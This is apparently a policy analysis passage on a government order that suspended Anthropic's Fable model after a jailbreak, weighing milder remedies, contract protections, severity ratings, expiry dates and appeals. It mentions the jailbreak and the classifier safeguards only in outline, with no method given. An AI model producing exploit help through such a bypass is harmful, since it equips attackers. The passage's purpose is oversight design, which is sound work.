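A provider can switch off a model in hours, but it may need weeks to build a nationality check. If an official orders the check without allowing time to build it, the provider will switch the model off for everyone. In an emergency, the government could order the provider to block the dangerous kind of request immediately and give it longer to set up the nationality check.

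Commerce and Anthropic settled the June dispute between themselves, and the companies that depended on Fable had no say. Spencer Fane advises customers to make sure their contracts cover government shutdowns, including who pays for moving to another model and when the customer can cancel. The small refunds that usually cover an outage are not enough for an 18-day shutdown, which may still be too short to end a contract. Spencer Fane also recommends that vendors promise to warn customers about any pending export order.

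Contracts can't make a replacement model work, so a customer has to test one beforehand. Restoring access to a model also takes time. Anthropic brought Fable back on its own services on 1 July but could only promise to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

### Remedies between a warning and a shutdown

The government had several milder options in June. From the least to the most disruptive, they were:

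1. Give Anthropic the prompts that exposed the problem and a deadline for fixing it.
2. Require Fable to send a wider range of security requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did when a classifier flagged one.
3. Limit Fable's security functions to verified users.
4. Suspend the model.

Sacks's account suggests that officials tried something like the first option. The second would have left most people almost unaffected. Even if a broader filter had doubled the share of sessions that triggered the safeguards, from roughly 5% to 10%, about 90% would still have run normally, while suspension stopped all sessions.

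When officials decide how far down the list to go, the most important evidence is how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other models. A published method that let anyone write Mythos-quality exploits would justify suspending the model within 90 minutes if Anthropic couldn't block it. A method that finds bugs Claude Haiku 4.5 can also find would justify at most the first option on the list.

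The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting would give officials and companies a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, but companies shouldn't rate jailbreaks of their own models when a bad rating could lead to a product being taken off the market. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests safeguards and could compare the model with others before the order or, in an emergency, within days of it.

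### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

The House members asked Lutnick who could restore access and what criteria that person would use. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. A workable order would answer these questions when the government issues it. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and applies equally to all frontier developers. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism.

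An expiry date on emergency orders would help more than most procedural safeguards. For example, an order could lapse after seven days unless officials showed that the jailbreak gave users substantially more than they could get elsewhere. If Anthropic's retest is right, the June order would then have ended on 19 June, 11 days earlier than it did. Otherwise, the government could have renewed it by presenting its evidence.

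Orders should be open to review even where there is a case for giving officials more freedom. Some of their evidence may be classified, and a detailed public explanation could teach attackers how to repeat the jailbreak. A company might also drag out an appeal while people misused its model. These are reasons to let a judge or a panel with security clearance see the evidence in private, and to keep the order in force until they decide. The House members had offered to hold a classified meeting.

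Informal requests need the same treatment as formal orders. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol without a published order, and Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the export controls ended. If the rules cover only formal letters, an official can avoid them by phoning the company. The government could record every request to delay or restrict a model, set an end date for each, and tell excluded customers whom to ask.
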